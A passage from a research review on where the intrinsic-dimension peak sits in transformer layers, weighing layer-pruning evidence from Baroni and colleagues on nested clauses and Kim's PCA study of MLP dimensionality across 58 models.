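No boundary clearly matches either edge of the ID peak. The sensitive layers at the start come before the dimension has risen far, and those at the end come well after it has fallen. The mid-depth transition lies inside the peak, a few layers past the maximum in Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL. This is compatible with a network that adds information from the context until about mid-depth and then starts preparing the output, since the dimension would begin to fall once the network stopped adding information. But in three of the four models, the peak and the transition are both near the middle,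 so they would roughly coincide even if they were unrelated.

OPT would be a much better test because its ID peaks late. If the peak and the transition are linked, OPT's updates should shrink and its prediction neurons should appear at correspondingly late layers. Lad, Sun, Csordás and their colleagues did not include OPT in their main comparisons.

Cheng and colleagues had called for experiments that remove layers inside and outside the ID peak. Baroni and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2026, using their sentences with four clauses. In all six models, pruning tended to affect nested clauses more than clauses joined by "and". In four of the six, accuracy dipped clearly when they pruned layers within the peak. In Qwen, the dip specific to nested sentences came just after the peak. In Gemma, a dip came late in the peak but was stronger for the sentences joined by "and".

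This is the most direct evidence that the peak layers do something particular, because it links an intervention at those layers to sentences with nested clauses. It also seems to conflict with the finding that middle layers are the easiest to delete. Both findings can hold if the operations that nested clauses need contribute little to predicting an average token, because the damage would then be hard to detect across a million tokens of ordinary text.

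The location of the dips is weaker evidence because, as with the probe plateaus, the peak is so broad that a randomly placed dip would often fall inside it. If the chance were 44% for each model, at least four of six independent models would show a dip there about 23% of the time. Pruning also did not separate right-branching sentences, such as the one about Bill and the driver, from their counterparts, so the effect may be specific to deep nesting.

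Cheng and colleagues also proposed constraining the dimension of particular layers while the model processes language. None of the intervention studies discussed here does this. Deleting a layer removes its whole update, so one cannot tell from the damage whether performance depended on the high dimension itself or only on some of the information that came with it. A better test would keep the layer, project its representations onto fewer directions, and compare the damage with that from an equally large change that preserves the dimension.

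Kim (2026), in *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA*, asks whether every layer needs an equally wide MLP block. In 58 open models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters, reconstructing MLP activity to a fixed accuracy usually took more principal components in the middle layers than in the outer ones. This is a linear dimension of the units inside the MLP, not the nearest-neighbour ID of the residual stream. Narrowing the middle blocks would therefore test how much capacity their updates require, but even then the dimension of the last-token representations might still rise through attention.
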